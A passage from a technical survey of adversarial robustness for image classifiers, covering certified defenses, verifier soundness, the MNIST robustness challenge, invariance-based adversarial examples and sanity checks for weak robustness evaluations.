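R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

If f is more consistent, with pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius grows to 1.16.

The proof starts from the fact that an adversary who moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. With two classes, Cohen and colleagues ask which f, among all those with the same pA, would lose the most probability for the top class when the cloud moves a distance d. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, the top class's probability falls to

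Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

In the example with pA = 0.9, moving the input by 0.5 lowers the top class's probability to 61% for the worst-case f, and moving it by 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Every other f with the same pA keeps at least that much probability, so g cannot change its answer before the input has moved 0.64. A further proof shows that pA and pB alone cannot justify a larger radius.

Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, it works for networks far too large for exact verification. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 distance of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%, and 12% at a distance of 3.0, with a clean accuracy of 44%. Even a distance of 3.0 is small for images this large, since an adversary who spread it evenly over 1,000 pixels could change each by only about 24 of the 255 brightness steps.

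Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling and has a small chance of being wrong, which the evaluator sets. If f gives the same class for all 1,000 noisy copies of an input, then with 99.9% confidence pA is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. That is the largest radius any network can get with these settings, however robust it is. The certificate also applies to g, not f, and each answer from g takes many runs of f.

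### Recent certified results

Another way to get L2 certificates is to design networks whose outputs cannot change quickly. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. If this constant is 1 for the logits as a whole, measured in L2, the gap between any two logits can change by at most √2 times the size of the perturbation. If the top logit leads every other by 0.5, then no perturbation smaller than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, can change the prediction. Computing this certificate takes one ordinary run of the network and no sampling.

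*LipNeXt* (January 2026) scaled such networks up to a billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy passed those of the earlier networks SLL (64.8% at an L2 budget of 36/255) and AOL (56.4% at 72/255). At 108/255, AOL's 49.0% was still higher. The largest of these budgets is about 0.42, which is still smaller than RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5.

Training on images from diffusion models also raises certified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, reports improvements of up to eight points and cites one study that found a gain of about 5% for each doubling of the training set. According to the survey, this probably cannot continue indefinitely.

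In May 2026, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* reported higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, than any method in an earlier comparison of certified defenses. On ImageNet, methods that use diffusion models still had higher certified accuracy, although they took 9 to 12 times as long to run.

Work on L∞ certificates still uses small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), like other recent work, trains seven-layer networks, while the RobustBench leader has 94 layers. The paper's largest perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, the same as in 2018.

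### The CLEVER score

Lipschitz constants are hard to compute for networks whose design does not limit them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proposed estimating them, and presented the resulting CLEVER score as an "attack-independent robustness metric" for any neural network classifier. Let m be the correct class's lead over another class in logits, and let L be the maximum rate at which that lead can change near the image. No perturbation smaller than m/L can reverse the lead. If m = 2 and L = 10, for example, the lead survives any perturbation smaller than 0.2.

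CLEVER computes gradients at many random points near the image and uses extreme value theory to estimate L from the largest ones. If the estimate is 4 when the true value is 10, the score is 0.5, more than twice the distance that m and the true L guarantee.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the estimate can be wrong by any amount. The counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network:

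h(x) = ceil(c · x) / c

Here "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. With c = 255, h moves each pixel by less than one brightness step, so the network works almost as before. But the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, so CLEVER's random samples suggest that the network is extremely robust.

CLEVER is only meant for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase does not have, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. The new function meets the condition, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a point on them arbitrarily small. Goodfellow wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," and also said that rounding errors inside a computer can accidentally have the same effect as the ramps, without any warning from CLEVER.

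*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is the CLEVER team's reply to Goodfellow. The team intends the score for network designers, who know about any rounding step and can use BPDA to approximate gradients through it. The team also computes the score from logits, which avoids the saturated softmax that defeated attacks on defensive distillation. On an ImageNet network, the average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 with no defense, 0.102 with fewer brightness levels and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The masking no longer raised the score, and the team considered Goodfellow's concerns resolved.

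This answers the staircase example but not the broader objection. Goodfellow had already granted that users can get reasonable estimates if they know about the masking and remove it. Users who don't know about it get a high score with no sign that anything is wrong. A badly chosen BPDA replacement can also distort the score, just as it can weaken an attack.

### Rounding errors

Certificates can fail too. Most verifiers treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find adversarial examples for images that the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues had certified. Their method has three steps:

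1. Darken a test image to the point where the verifier still certifies it but rejects a very slightly darker version.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that leaves the correct class with almost no lead.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, staying within the budget, until rounding errors tip the network into a wrong answer.

They tried 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR-10 images on five standard implementations of the same network operations and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, a fast method for graphics processors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

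Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of published certificates are false. CROWN, whose limits are looser, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. But when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's design and weights, they could make CROWN certify an input for which they then found adversarial examples on all five implementations. This matters to anyone who relies on a verifier to approve networks from strangers.

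Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying at a budget of 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough and a malicious designer can scale up the effect of rounding errors. A verifier could instead round all its bounds outward, but its certificates would then hold only for particular implementations. Networks restricted to coarse number values could avoid the problem entirely, though researchers had studied them much less.

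### Faulty verifiers and VNN-COMP

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Ordinary programming errors can make it unsound, and these errors are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. At the 2023 VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, the tool Marabou certified every case in one set of tests. No other tool had found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

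*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on cases where the answer is known. The team trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular altered inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that both AutoAttack and PGD with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts had missed. Any verifier that certifies one of those inputs has a fault.

The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 of them. Two other leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each certified ten in its worst configuration. Both used a software library that mishandled layers that average small patches of their input. The library assumed that the distance between neighboring patches always equals their width. The library's developers fixed the error once they had the counterexamples. Marabou's developers suspected a problem with an outside solver but did not find the exact cause.

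The same 206 inputs also support the case for proof, because very strong attacks had failed on all of them. But Zhou and colleagues had trained the networks to hide these counterexamples, so the result doesn't show how often attacks miss adversarial examples on ordinary networks.

VNN-COMP now includes a version of SoundnessBench. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the organizers handle wrong and conflicting answers. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the second tool must produce its counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, the proof was wrong. A false proof can still earn points if no tool finds a counterexample.

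Rounding errors complicate this rule. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so a proof and a counterexample for the same case could both count as correct. Since 2026, the altered input must stay exactly within the limits. If the network's output then misses the required result by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample gets its points, but the organizers don't penalize a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that the outcome in these borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

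The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track and had one answer marked wrong. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 cases and no wrong answers. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers and nnenum had 58. The wrong-answer counts include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they don't measure soundness alone.

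The organizers want to eventually require verifiers to output their proofs. Some tools already produce proofs that a separate program can check, so a user needs to trust only the checker, not the much more complicated verifier.

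## MNIST and the view that small-perturbation tests measure the wrong thing

Attacks and proofs cover only inputs within a chosen perturbation budget. Some critics doubt that robustness within an Lp budget means much, even when the evidence for it is good. Most of these critics' experiments use MNIST.

MNIST became the first robustness benchmark because it is simple. Szegedy and colleagues fooled networks on its digits in 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues then proposed small Lp changes to the digits as a toy task for comparing models, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues recount in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The task was harder than expected, but by 2019 researchers thought they had nearly solved it, though only on MNIST.

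### The 2017 challenge

In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues invited outsiders to attack one of their adversarially trained MNIST networks. They wrote on the challenge's web page that they wanted to clarify how robust MNIST networks could be and hoped designers of later defenses would hold similar challenges (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Entrants could change each pixel of the 10,000 test images by up to 0.3. They sent the altered images to the organizers, who ran the network on them.

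The challenge was black-box at first. The organizers published the training code and the network's design but kept the weights secret. They also published a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that let anyone check afterwards that they had not swapped the network. They stopped taking black-box entries on October 15, 2017, and released the weights within days. The white-box leaderboard opened in November and closed in May 2022. The table gives some of the results.

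| Access | Attack | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | PGD on an ordinarily trained network | June 2017 | 96.81% |
| Black-box | PGD on three adversarially trained copies | July 2017 | 93.54% |
| Black-box | AdvGAN (a network that generates perturbations) | September 2017 | 92.76% |
| White-box | PGD, 100 steps, 50 random starts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| White-box | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
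| White-box | Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| White-box | Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

In almost four years, outsiders with full access to the network lowered its accuracy by only 1.62 percentage points, or 162 images. The 88.00% is still an upper bound, but the many failed attempts with varied methods are good evidence that the true figure is close to it.

The robustness ends abruptly, however. Mądry and colleagues reported that accuracy drops sharply just above 0.3, the budget they had used in training.

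### How a threshold cancels the perturbation

The network is small enough to inspect, and Mądry and colleagues looked at its weights to see what it had learned. The first layer has 32 filters, each a small grid of weights that the network applies all over the image. After adversarial training, only three filters still did anything, and each of those had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter computes

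ReLU(αx − β)

for each pixel x, where α and β are constants. The result is zero unless the pixel is brighter than β/α. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, an adversary who brightens a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 changes nothing in the rest of the network.

Binarization goes further and rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, which protects white pixels too. With a threshold of 0.5 and a budget of 0.3, it works like this:

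| Original pixel | What the adversary can make of it | After binarization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 to 0.3 | always 0 |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 to 1 | always 1 |
| 0.4 (gray) | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 or 1 |

A perturbation of at most 0.3 can flip a binarized pixel only if the original pixel is gray, and MNIST has few gray pixels. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that in an average MNIST image, over 80% of pixels are exactly black or white and only 6% are between 0.2 and 0.8. An adversary with a budget of 0.3 can therefore flip at most about 47 of the 784 binarized pixels.

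The idea that binarization might defeat attacks on MNIST is older than the challenge. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) pointed out that networks trained on nearly black-and-white digits are easily confused by anything else. It suggested that this might explain almost all the success of adversarial examples on MNIST, and that the cleaning steps common in document scanning would undo the attacks.

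Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave a theoretical account of why such data is easy. Mądry was a co-author, so the challenge's organizers and its critics agree on this point. To imitate MNIST, they studied a model in which each of two classes has a template of black and white pixels, and every image is a copy of its class's template with some pixels flipped at random. If black is −1 and white is +1, thresholding at 0 exactly undoes any change smaller than 1 per pixel. A classifier with a threshold can therefore learn the task from a single training image, whether or not an adversary perturbs the images it is tested on.

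They compared this with a model in which pixel values vary continuously around the template according to a normal distribution. Thresholding no longer restores the original image in this model. For a fixed perturbation budget, every learning method needs about √d times as many examples to be robust as to be accurate on unaltered images, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For an image the size of an MNIST digit, √d is 28.

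Schmidt and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. Replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take a wide range of values. They suspect that thresholding explains many of the successful defenses on MNIST.

### Can someone build the threshold in by hand?

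Mądry and colleagues tested whether a threshold could replace adversarial training on MNIST. They built the features they had found in the robust network into another network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

Tramèr and colleagues got the opposite result by binarizing the inputs of an ordinary network. A white-box iterative attack with a budget of 0.3 caused an error rate of at most 11.4%, about the same as for the challenge network.

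The two experiments probably built in different kinds of thresholding. The kind of filter that adversarial training produced removes changes to dark pixels but passes on changes to bright ones. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, an adversary who darkens a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 halves the filter's output, from 0.6 to 0.3. Full binarization removes that change too. Schmidt and colleagues found that fixed filters helped without adversarial training, but they reported near-record robustness only at the much smaller budget of 0.1.

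Other groups measured accuracies below 88.6% for binarized networks. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that binarization raised an ordinary network's accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.3 from 0% to 74.64%, measured with 100 steps of PGD from one starting point. In the broadest test, which combined many attacks, a binarized network had 64% accuracy, though this was a different network, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The 74.64% may also be too high, because rounding destroys gradients and a single gradient attack could easily have missed adversarial examples. Binarization alone gives much of the challenge network's robustness, though perhaps not all of it.

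Adversarial training and binarization also work together. When the 2019 study combined them, accuracy was 87.13% at a budget of 0.35, more than double that of adversarial training alone. The challenge network's method was closely fitted to a budget of 0.3.

### Attacks outside the L∞ budget

The challenge rules favored attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, ignored the limit of 0.3 and tried to keep the L1 distance small instead. L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes. Their elastic-net attack (EAD) adds an L1 term to the Carlini and Wagner objective:

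minimize c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here β sets the weight of the L1 term, which favors changing a few pixels a lot over changing many slightly. Sharma and Chen ran the attack on three undefended networks and tried the resulting images on the challenge network. When they required the undefended networks to be wrong by a margin of κ = 30, 94.5% of the images also fooled the challenge network.

The changes to each image added up to 34.3 on average, about 15% of the 235 that the challenge allowed (0.3 for each of 784 pixels). But the largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.97, almost the whole way from black to white. The attack was not intended to contradict the claim about L∞ robustness and does not do so, because that claim covers only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

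Sharma and Chen argue that their changes visually distort the image very little, so L∞ is a poor measure of what people notice. Their supporting pictures show examples made with a smaller margin, κ = 10, at which only 39.9% of images fooled the network. At κ = 30, the average L2 change was 4.2, and Mądry and colleagues had observed that changes of about that size can make people misread a digit too. The attack is convincing evidence against using L∞ as the only measure, but the 94.5% success rate overstates how often a barely visible change would work.

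They also tried to retrain the network for larger budgets. At 0.4 and above, accuracy fell to about 11% even on unaltered digits, roughly what a network would score by always giving the same answer. Other groups later managed to train MNIST networks at 0.4, so the failure came from the training procedure, not the task.

Rotating the digits exposes the same weakness without large changes to single pixels. Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit by 20 degrees and then ran an iterative attack with the usual budget of 0.3. Both the network of Mądry and colleagues and the binarized network classified only 65% of the images correctly, although each misclassified fewer than 5% of digits that were rotated but not attacked. When the team also flipped five random pixels per image, both networks' accuracy fell below 50%. People easily read slightly tilted digits, so these failures are hard to excuse.

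### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, argued that MNIST was far from solved and offered a different kind of classifier. Their "analysis by synthesis" (ABS) model learns to draw each digit and then asks which digit would best explain the image in front of it. It has ten generators, one per digit. For each class c, it searches for the generator input z that gives the highest score:

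score(c) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

G_c(z) is the image that the generator produces from z, σ is a constant, and the penalty is larger for unusual values of z. The model tries 8,000 random values of z per class, improves the best one with 50 gradient steps, and picks the class with the highest score.

The squared distance in the formula changes only gradually as the input moves, which limits what an L2 adversary can do. Suppose the closest "3" the model can draw is 5 away from the input and the closest "8" is 8 away. If the adversary moves the input by 1, the "3" is at most 6 away and the "8" is at least 7 away. Ignoring the penalties, the answer cannot change until the input has moved by at least 1.5, half the difference between the original distances.

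Schott and colleagues used this reasoning to calculate an average guaranteed L2 distance of 0.69. The guarantee assumes that the search over z finds the closest image, which they consider nearly true in practice.

They also tested a version with binarized inputs, Binary ABS, and compared both with other networks under many attacks. For each image and distance metric, they kept the smallest change that any attack found to cause a misclassification. The table gives the median of these changes, the size at which half of the images are misclassified. Its last column gives accuracy at the usual L∞ budget.

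| Network | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ | Accuracy at L∞ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0% |
| Ordinary network, binarized inputs | 11 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 64% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 4 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 88% |
| ABS | 22 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 8% |
| Binary ABS | 36 | 1.3 | 0.44 | 77% |

The challenge network was barely more robust than an ordinary network under L2, and changing four pixels was usually enough to fool it. Mądry and colleagues had thought it much more robust under L2, with good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5, because they had tested it with PGD. Schott and colleagues found much smaller changes that fooled it by using the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's predictions. At a distance of 1.5, accuracy was 88% under an iterative gradient attack and 37% under the Boundary Attack. A likely cause is the network's thresholds, since a pixel below the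 threshold has no gradient for PGD to follow.

The choice of 0.3 also affects the comparison under L∞. Binary ABS had the larger median, but Mądry and colleagues' network had the higher accuracy at 0.3. Schott and colleagues point out that Binary ABS would have had the higher accuracy at 0.35.

Schott and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art robustness under all three norms, but neither version of ABS achieved this alone. ABS led under L2 but was weak under L∞. Binary ABS led under L0 and in median L∞ distance but was slightly behind the challenge network under L2. Both versions also run a search for every image, which makes gradients hard to compute. They admitted that this might give their model an unfair advantage, and tried to compensate with attacks that need no gradients and one designed for ABS, which moves the image step by step toward the best drawing of a wrong digit. ABS was not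 ready for harder tasks, since a first attempt on CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

Their best argument for ABS is that many of the altered digits that fooled it looked to people like something between the old digit and the new one. The changes that fooled the challenge network were visible but made little sense as digits. By this standard, a robust network should fail only on images where people also start to be unsure of the digit.

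### When the right answer changes

All these attacks are designed to make a network change its answer when it shouldn't. A network can also fail by keeping its answer when the digit has become a different one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call an input that causes this second kind of failure an invariance-based adversarial example (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020).

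Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people see image x as a different digit. Standard robust accuracy assumes the perturbation budget ε is below ε*(x), so the original label stays correct. If ε is larger, a network gets credit for giving the original label to an image that now shows a different digit.

Binarization makes such cases easy to construct. At a budget of 0.4, an adversary can draw a new stroke in gray by raising black pixels to 0.4, and can fade an old stroke by lowering white pixels to 0.6. A person sees both changes, but a threshold at 0.5 removes them. Jacobsen and colleagues show a "1" and a "4" that look quite different to people but become identical after binarization.

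To find out how common the problem is, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 random test digits and altered each one automatically in four steps:

1. Take the training images of other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize them slightly, in ways that should not change what they show.
3. Find the one closest to the test image.
4. Move the test image as far toward it as the budget allows.

One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in a program that enforced the budget. Forty people then labeled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. The team counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

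| Alteration | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automatic, L0 (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% |
| Automatic, L∞ 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, L∞ 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, L∞ 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, L∞ 0.4 | 88% |

Even the usual budget of 0.3 is therefore too large for a fair number of digits. The team then tested several networks on the automatically altered images that people read as a new digit, and recorded how often each network's label matched the human one.

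| Network | Agreement at L∞ 0.3 | Agreement at L∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 0% | 8% |

All the robust networks did worse than the undefended one, but the numbers of images were small. At 0.3 there were 21, and the undefended network was right on about seven of them. In the earlier version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues had reported 0% for their undefended network as well. Tramèr and colleagues supported the comparison better with a further experiment, in which they trained a series of networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

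The same team tested a network by Zhang and colleagues that had a certified accuracy of 87% for perturbations of up to 0.4. Across all 100 automatically altered images, including those that people still read as the original digit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

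The proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong thing. If people see a new digit in 88% of the images altered by hand, and the certificate fixes the network's answer on 87% of images, then both must be true of at least 75% of images. For roughly three quarters of the test set, in other words, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer on some permitted input. (The estimate is rough because it relies on only 50 edited digits.)

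In principle, the problem could be solved with a distance that places every image of a digit closer to all other images of that digit than to any image of a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as perfect classification, because anyone who had it could label a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbor. A practical budget therefore has to be either too small to cover every harmless change or large enough to include some that alter the digit.

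Tramèr and colleagues explain that these faulty networks do well on ordinary test images because MNIST digits are centered, straightened and nearly binary, so shortcuts work on them that would fail on handwriting in general. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an "8", and changes of 0.4 per pixel hardly affect that number. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

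This objection is weaker against the usual test on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 examples in which the perturbation changes the image's meaning, but these use budgets of 25/255 and 32/255, three to four times the standard 8/255. Their finding that training at small budgets also does harm comes from MNIST alone. They say they chose MNIST because it was the only image task with networks robust enough to show the effect, and they expect the effect to appear on other tasks as robustness improves.

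### A contest with no limit on the image

If no budget is right, a test could drop the budget and let people decide what an image shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest of this kind. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any image that every human judge agreed clearly showed one or the other. Google Research's announcement of the contest, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, stressed that attackers did not have to start from a test image.

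A defense could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or decline to answer. Declining never counted as a mistake during an attack, but to qualify, a defense had to label at least 80% of a hidden set of ordinary images correctly. Attackers received the defense's code and weights, and one confident mistake was enough to break it. Half of the prize money would go to the first defense to survive for 90 days, and the other half to successful attackers.

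The organizers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that rotated and shifted the image. They expected some defenses to pass only because they suited these particular attacks, and they meant the main contest to expose those defenses. The main contest would start only after someone had conclusively beaten the warm-up.

That apparently never happened. The contest's project page, *unrestricted adversarial examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), describes the warm-up as under way and the main contest as yet to come. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an entry in a directory of software projects, lists the last code change as September 2020. The idea has produced no results to compare with those from Lp tests, though it has not been refuted. It also needs human judges for every attack, which makes it much slower and more expensive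 than running PGD.

### The case for the small test

Defenders of Lp tests do not consider them sufficient. Mądry and colleagues called robustness to a well-defined class of attacks a "stepping stone" and wrote that better measures of visual similarity were an important subject for later work. The main reason to start with small Lp changes is still Carlini and colleagues' argument that defenses that fail against them will almost certainly fail harder tests. Brown and Carlini, two critics of Lp tests, also required defenses in their contest to beat limited attacks before facing unlimited ones.

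The argument holds if the budget is too small to change the right answer. An unrestricted adversary can always choose a small perturbation, so a defense that fails the small-perturbation test also fails against that adversary. The word "almost" covers adversaries who can't control individual pixels, such as someone who puts a sticker on a road sign. A defense that passes the test can still fail on rotations, perturbations measured in other norms, or new images, as the challenge network showed.

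In the invariance experiments, which this argument leaves out, training MNIST networks to score better on the small-perturbation test made them worse at detecting real changes to a digit. Failing the test is still informative, but a higher score is not always progress, especially when the perturbation budget is large enough that people start to see a different digit.

### MNIST in recent papers

Researchers still use MNIST in 2026, and how much their results mean depends on the question. Weightless neural networks store patterns in memory tables and need binary inputs, so pixels must first be converted to binary using a threshold. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether an attacker can deliberately push pixels across that threshold. It compares random changes with two kinds of attack, one that queries the network and one that transfers examples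 from a substitute. MNIST suits this question well, and its small size is an advantage, as it is for exact verification.

MNIST is less suitable for showing that a general defense works. An L∞ result at 0.3 means little unless it clearly beats an ordinary network with binarized inputs, and the published figures for such networks range from 64% to almost 89%. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) measures accuracy on MNIST at every budget from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01, which shows whether robustness collapses just past a favored budget. Near 0.4, though, high accuracy may be a fault, because careful editing within that budget can turn most digits into others. The paper also uses CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small set of photographs, where binarizing the inputs offers no such shortcut.

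*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) replaces MNIST with three datasets in the same format: QMNIST (digits), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (clothing). Its largest L∞ budget is 55/255, or about 0.22, which is below the range where the invariance study found digits changing.

Robustness rankings on MNIST may also not hold on other data. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) fine-tuned several pretrained networks on four datasets and then attacked them. MobileNet did well on MNIST under almost all the attacks, but ResNet-50 stood out for its robustness on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

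*MLS-Bench* (2026) also uses MNIST to test AI agents that do research. In one task, an agent must write a better adversarial training method, which is scored by robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The agent may change the training attack and the loss but not the network's design or the attacks used for scoring, so it can't add a thresholding layer. An improvement that appeared only on MNIST would still be weak evidence of a better method, because a network can learn thresholding through adversarial training alone.

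## How to tell that an evaluation was too weak

Showing that an evaluation is flawed can be much easier than refuting the robustness claim it supports, which usually takes a better attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by finding a mistake in one line, without proving the opposite. Similarly, rejecting an evaluation removes the reason to think the defense is strong, without showing that it is weak.

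### Results that cannot be right

Many of the checks compare two adversaries, one of whom can do everything the other can and more. The stronger adversary can always copy the weaker one, so true robust accuracy can't be higher against the stronger one. If the measured accuracy is higher, the stronger adversary's attack missed some adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs in 2018, most of them of this kind, and Carlini and colleagues included them in their 2019 checklist.

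PGD should do at least as well as the one-step fast gradient sign method, because an iterative attack can take the same step and then keep improving. If the one-step attack does better, PGD is probably stuck at a point where no small change raises the loss but the network still classifies the input correctly. Plotting the loss at each step helps confirm this. The loss should mostly rise, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

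Running an attack for more steps can't raise the model's accuracy if the attack keeps the best image it has found, so an attack that shows accuracy rising with more steps probably has a bug. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the attack hasn't converged. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate no longer increases. They write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though attacks on some defenses have needed a million.

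A larger budget ε permits every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy must never rise as ε grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a violation of this rule, in which the success rate of APGD against one ballot-reading network did not increase steadily with the budget. The researchers attributed this to rounding errors and used a modified DLR loss to avoid them. With no limit on the budget, the adversary can replace the image with a picture of something else, so accuracy must reach zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until it reaches zero.

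White-box access can't make an adversary weaker, because the adversary can ignore the weights and run any black-box attack. Evaluators therefore suspect gradient masking when attacks that don't use gradients do better than attacks that do. AutoAttack's automatic warning is based on the same comparison. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image and looking for a pattern in the images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. Gradient-free attacks can also do better on a network that really is robust, such as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

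Random noise uses no information about the network, so it should almost never find an adversarial example on an image where an optimized attack failed. The checklist suggests trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image.

Finally, if accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy, the attack has turned some of the network's wrong answers into right ones instead of leaving those images unchanged.

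### The gray-image argument

The sharpest check needs only the published results. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let g be the solid gray image in which every pixel is 0.5. For any image x and any pixel i,

0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, so |xᵢ − 0.5| ≤ 0.5

The L∞ distance between x and g is therefore at most 0.5. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can turn every test image into g. The network gives g some answer, say "cat", and that answer is wrong for every test image that doesn't show a cat. So

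robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 ≤ share of test images in the most common class

If an attack can turn every CIFAR-10 image the same gray, accuracy under that attack can't exceed 10%, the score from always guessing one of the ten equally common classes. A randomized defense can't do better on average, because the gray image contains no information about the original. The limit doesn't apply if the defense can reject inputs and the paper counts rejecting the gray image as a success.

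The same reasoning works at smaller budgets. If two images have different labels and no pixel differs by more than 2ε, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, and any label the network gives it is wrong for at least one of the two. Carlini and colleagues give a related limit for L2 on MNIST, where the median distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9. Any claim of a median robustness of 9 or more must therefore be false.

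Reviewers sometimes miss these contradictions. The published paper on a defense called Sabre reported both accuracy of about 92.66% at a budget of 0.5 and accuracy that rose under attack, as Carlini (2024) noted in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

### Diagnosing a results table

Suppose a paper on a new CIFAR-10 defense reports these invented figures:

| Attack | L∞ budget | Accuracy |
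|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% |
| Random noise, 10,000 tries per image | 8/255 | 80% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 8/255 | 52% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 61% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 8/255 | 47% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 128/255 | 38% |

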